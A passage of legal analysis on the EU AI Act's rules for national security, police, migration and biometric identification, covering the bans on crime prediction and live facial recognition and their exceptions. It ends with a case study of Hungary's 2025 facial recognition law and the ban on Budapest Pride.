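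Statewatch expects the question to reach the Court. If a contractor's system wrongly flagged someone as a threat and that person sued, the judges would have to decide whether the exclusion protects the contractor or only the state, and how much a government must prove. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court allowed blanket data retention only against a threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable". Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply that standard to AI, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether rulings about electronic communications extend that far. The judges would also have to decide whether the system's purpose was still "exclusively" national security if its results ended up in an ordinary criminal file.

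Bertuzzi suggested that putting the exemption in the Act would let national courts apply it, with less scrutiny from the Court of Justice. National courts will probably hear these cases first, but Article 2(3) is EU law, so they can refer questions about it to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds them.

### Other law that still applies

Uses outside the Act remain subject to other law. Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in place. The General Data Protection Regulation and its counterpart for police have their own national-security exceptions, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 rulings confine these to purely governmental work. If an intelligence service's system relies on personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would apply.

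The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state and has no general exclusion for national security. The Council of Europe's newer convention on AI does have one, though it includes a reminder of states' existing human-rights obligations. National constitutions also apply. The Dutch digital-rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that for this reason the Act's exemptions would make little difference in practice, and that it is wrong to assume that whatever the Act exempts is allowed.

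Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured. She told the same journalists that in most cases oversight begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess and register many high-risk systems before using them. These requirements do not apply to excluded systems, so someone may have to discover that such a system exists before oversight can begin.

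## Special rules for police, migration and biometric identification

The Act covers police forces and border agencies whenever they use AI outside the security exclusion. Much of their AI use is high-risk, and one of the bans in Article 5 applies only to law enforcement. But the Act relaxes several rules for them, mostly those on openness.

### High-risk uses in Annex III

Annex III lists five uses of AI in law enforcement:

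- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- polygraphs and similar tools;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, if not solely by profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

It lists four more in migration, asylum and border control:

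- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person entering the EU poses;
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by checking travel documents.

A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The European Commission distinguishes this from one-to-one checks, which the Act does not regulate. A passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo is one such check.

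### The ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. For example, a police force may not run software that picks out likely burglars using only their age, address and school records.

The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it. According to Statewatch, this means police can use these techniques on people they have already singled out, but not to single people out of a large dataset.

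The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A system that also uses a fact about the person, such as a previous conviction, may fall outside the ban and count only as high-risk. The ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places rather than people.

### Live facial recognition in public spaces

Article 5(1)(h) bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Commission points out that even a 0.1% error rate matters in a large crowd. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, it could mean 100 false matches.

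The Act allows exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or rape, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

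Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. They have to go through these steps:

1. **Find a legal basis.** The member state must already have a law permitting this use. Without one, the ban applies even to the search for the child. States must notify the Commission of such laws, and may make them stricter than the Act.
2. **Assess and register.** The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. In an urgent case they can register it afterwards, but the Act makes no such allowance for the assessment.
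3. **Get authorisation.** A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.
4. **Keep to the target.** The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, with limits on time, place and the people covered. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone.
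5. **Stop if refused.** If the court or authority rejects the request, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.
6. **Notify.** The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority.

Statewatch notes that the Act does not define what counts as a single "use". A month of scanning at ten stations might therefore need one authorisation or many.

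Ireland and Denmark are not fully bound by the ban or the Act's other rules on police biometrics and crime prediction, because they have treaty opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice cooperation. Statewatch points out that Irish measures must still comply with EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

There is no complete public list of the national laws that permit live biometric identification, and the Commission does not have to publish the laws it receives. The German state of Hesse passed such a law in December 2024, and police began using live facial recognition near Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. Statewatch reported in early 2025 that Sweden and the Czech Republic were planning laws, but this does not mean that either has passed one.

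### Searching recorded footage

Police more often search for a face in footage they already have, which the Act calls "post" remote biometric identification. This is high-risk but not prohibited. The Act requires no special national law for it, and police can use it for any criminal offence, not just the 16 kinds listed for live use.

Under Article 26(10), police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not run untargeted searches, without any link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. They also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match. They must record each use and report on their uses every year.

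However, police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. If a shop camera films a thief, identifying the thief from the footage probably falls under this exception. Identifying unknown suspects is one of the main reasons to search footage, so the authorisation rule may cover fewer searches than it first appears to.

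Like the other duties for Annex III systems, these conditions start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2030 for older systems that remain unchanged. The ban on live use has no such delay, so police have a reason to describe a borderline system as "post" rather than live.

### What police and migration authorities are spared

Five provisions relax the ordinary rules.

| Provision | What it removes | What remains |
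|---|---|---|
| Register (Article 49(4)) | The public entry for police and migration systems, and some of its content | A shorter entry in a non-public section |
| Two-person check (Article 14(5)) | The need for two qualified people to confirm a biometric match, where EU or national law considers this disproportionate | The general rules on human oversight |
| Urgent use (Article 46) | The need for police or civil protection authorities to get permission before using a system that has not been through a conformity assessment | A request for permission during or soon after use; if refused, they must stop and discard the results |
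| Transparency (Article 50) | Duties to disclose chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, where the law authorises the use to fight crime | Disclosure by chatbots that the public uses to report crimes; data protection law |
| Child abuse material (Article 5(1)(bb)) | The ban on generating it with AI, where national law gives authorities a defence | The ban in all other cases |

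Only the Commission and supervisory authorities can see the non-public section of the register. According to Statewatch, providers of systems registered there do not have to enter what data the systems use or how they operate. Police and migration authorities also leave out the summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment.

The exemption from the two-person check could matter more to someone a system wrongly identifies. It does not depend on an emergency, and a parliament could apply it to every police search. A face search can easily return a convincing lookalike, and the second person is there to catch the first person's mistake.

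Article 46 is narrower. It normally lets a market surveillance authority temporarily approve a system that has not been assessed, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases police can start using a system before it is approved, but the authority can approve it only after concluding that it meets the Act's technical requirements. Statewatch doubts that any existing AI system could resolve the emergencies this rule is meant for.

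The Article 50 exceptions concern criminal offences, so an immigration office could not rely on them to avoid telling asylum seekers that they are talking to a chatbot.

The Digital Omnibus on AI introduced the exception for child abuse material, which, like the ban itself, applies from 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain that authorities may legitimately generate such material to conduct criminal proceedings or to prevent, detect or investigate crime. For example, an officer might need it to infiltrate an abuse network. The exception also covers testing whether a system complies with the ban. The ban on intimate images of identifiable people without their consent has no such exception.

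### The critics' case

Statewatch argues that these provisions create a "silicon curtain" of secrecy. Besides the hidden register, it cites rules that let police delay or withhold information that deployers must normally give people affected by high-risk systems. Police may also test experimental systems on people without their consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test must not harm those people, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards, but people who never learn of a test can hardly check whether the police met either condition.

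The other main complaint is that the bans leave out migration. The ban on crime prediction does not stop a border agency from profiling travellers to predict who will overstay a visa. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaign groups, tried and failed to extend that ban to migration. The ban on live biometric identification covers only law enforcement, and the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Emotion recognition is banned in those settings because of the imbalance of power, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, whom Statewatch cites, argued that this reason applies even more strongly to policing and borders.

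The Act covers affected persons only if they are in the EU, so it does not protect people elsewhere who are affected by migration systems. An applicant in Nairobi whom an algorithm marks as a migration risk has no right to an explanation under the Act, though Statewatch acknowledges that data protection law or the Charter may provide such a right.

Statewatch also doubts that supervision can make up for the secrecy. It describes the data protection authorities that will supervise most of these systems as underfunded. It adds that police and migration authorities appear to have some control over supervisors' access to technical documents and over what supervisors share with each other.

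Police lobbying partly explains this. Europe's police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions in May 2022. The European Clearing Board, a less visible group of senior officers, later took credit for changes to the member states' position, including on the publication of police AI systems.

The usual defence of secrecy is that suspects could evade a tool if they knew how it worked. Statewatch accepts that there are arguments for keeping details of particular investigations secret, but wants the public to know what methods the police have. That seems right, because a suspect would learn very little from a public entry stating that a force uses facial recognition, and the Act could have kept sensitive technical details out of the entry.

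The Commission responds to the wider criticism by saying that the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification are narrow, that courts or independent authorities must authorise its use, and that EU and national law already strongly protect fundamental rights. On migration, the Act's defenders can point to the high-risk rules, which will require risk management, human oversight and impact assessments for the systems that campaigners wanted to ban. Recital 60 adds that states should not use AI to get around their obligations to refugees. These provisions constrain how an agency profiles travellers but do not address whether it should profile them at all.

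### Hungary's facial recognition law

Hungary shows how important the distinction between live and post identification is. On 18 March 2025, its parliament banned assemblies that breached a prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality" in the country's child-protection law, targeting events such as Budapest Pride. Under the official text in Magyar Közlöny's *2025. évi III. törvény* (2025), taking part became a minor offence once police at the scene had expressly said that the assembly was banned.

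Hungary's parliament also let police use facial recognition for every minor offence, including, in principle, jaywalking. Previously, police could use it only for minor offences punishable by detention. According to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, the amendments passed within 24 hours without public debate and took effect on 15 April 2025.

The system compares still images with a register of facial templates drawn from identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, two experts at a forensic institute must independently confirm a match. For minor offences, police can instead connect directly to the institute's system. It returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which one may be the suspect. Once Article 14(5) applies to this system, two people would have to confirm the match unless this is disproportionate under EU or national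 law.

Whether this counts as real-time use depends mainly on how quickly police identify someone. The Act's definition includes identification after "limited short delays", to prevent circumvention. The Commission's guidelines, as EDRi quotes them, treat a delay as significant at least when the person "is likely to have left the place". Nothing in the law requires police to wait, and EDRi argues that they could photograph a marcher, send the image and get a name while the march was still going on.

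This argument has two difficulties. First, EDRi had to infer from the legislation that police can connect to the system during a demonstration, and filed a freedom of information request to check. Second, Hungary could argue that the ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences, while Hungarian law classes attending a banned march as a lesser infraction. EDRi replies that European courts look at the nature of an offence and its penalty, not just its national label, and that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary.

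EDRi has the stronger argument about what the law permits. Identifying marchers on the spot would very probably count as real-time use, and identifying people for attending Pride fits none of the three permitted purposes. Searching the recordings a week later would be post identification, to which the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. Even once they do, police might avoid the authorisation requirement by describing each search as the initial identification of a suspect. EU data protection law and the Charter would apply to both uses.

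It is less clear how the police used the system. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride events in Budapest and Pécs, and that authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. The vans suggest that police were at least equipped to use facial recognition there, but they do not prove that police identified anyone in real time.

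A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the law's legality under the Act would depend on whether police used the software in real time or afterwards. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped negotiate the Act, thought that using the software at the march would also clearly breach the General Data Protection Regulation. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. In September 2025, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) called for infringement proceedings, through which the Commission can take a member state to court.

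The Commission does not appear to have opened such proceedings under the AI Act. The news site TrueQueer quotes it as "assessing the reply" from Hungary, which is weak evidence of how far it got. ECNL wrote a year after the law passed that the use of facial recognition remained unchallenged. So although the ban had been in force since February 2025, it did little to settle whether this law was compatible with it.

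Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May 2026. Police accepted Budapest Pride that June, although HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that the restrictive provisions were still in force. The same month, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) proposed repealing the assembly ban and returning automated facial recognition to its earlier, narrower scope.

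On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). That should remove the main ground for banning Pride, since the assembly ban relied on those provisions. But the power to use facial recognition for minor offences is in separate legislation, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed it. Unless it has, police can still use facial recognition on people suspected of other minor offences, including at demonstrations unrelated to Pride.
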